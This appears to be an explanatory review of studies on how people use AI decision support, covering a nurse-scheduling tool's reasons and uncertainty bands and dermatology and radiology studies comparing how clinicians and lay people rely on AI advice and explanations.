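*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* tested a tool that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift has too many staff. These suggestions are planning advice, not diagnoses or other class labels. The study had no correct schedule to compare them with, so it can show whether people accepted the advice but not whether they were right to accept it.

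The participants were 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each saw six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Their comments about the reasons were mostly positive, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the suggestions. Yet they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their self-confidence was 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without. Neither difference was significant, though a study of this size could detect only large effects.

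Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. When the suggestions came with reasons, people spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the suggestions, up from 18.8%, and 63.5% on the shift plan, down from 71.2%. The researchers conclude that people used the reasons as reassurance and checked less themselves. But the reasons added text to that part of the screen, so people would have spent more of their time there just to read it. The number of seconds they spent on the plan didn't reliably fall.

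The tool's forecasts of staffing needs could also include a shaded band showing their uncertainty. Participants' self-confidence was 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it. Lower self-confidence might be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but participants had often misread the band. When asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width. Participants averaged 0.38 out of 1 at identifying the days with the least uncertain forecasts of care demand, compared with 0.70 for the days with the lowest demand.

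Even people who understood the band didn't always know what to do with it. One experienced planner said that being told the program was uncertain was of little use, but also suggested that high uncertainty about absences could be a reason to plan extra staff.

### Clinicians and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes four forms of help. One was an AI's prediction and confidence level without an explanation, and the others used a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

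Physicians did best with the prediction alone, and written explanations improved their accuracy the least. Lay people became more accurate with every form of help, mainly because they followed a model that was usually right. They relied on it most when it came with a written explanation, which also made them more confident in their wrong answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that a wrong prediction hurt lay people more than a right one helped them. They might have done better without help if the model had been less accurate.

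Zewe reports that the physicians were resilient to wrong advice. Orson Xu explains this by saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. But lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list the likely diagnoses for a skin disease, so part of the contrast could come from the different tasks rather than from medical training.

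Physicians also weren't always resilient to AI errors. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. This fits their explanation, since a clinician who sees the AI's answer first may not yet have a diagnosis to check it against. Asking clinicians to answer first may reduce over-reliance, but participants in Tschandl and colleagues' study always answered first, and the swapped probabilities still misled some of them.

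AI help can affect health professionals differently depending on their expertise in the task. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that with AI help, generalist doctors caught 92.5% of skin cancers, up from 64.6%, while expert dermatologists caught 86.3%, up from 84.2%. The generalists also raised more false alarms, as the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell by 6.3 percentage points. For the experts, that share stayed the same or rose.

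Experts may also be better at noticing when advice is poor. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice on a scale from −4 to 4. The difference was only 0.39 points among the other doctors.
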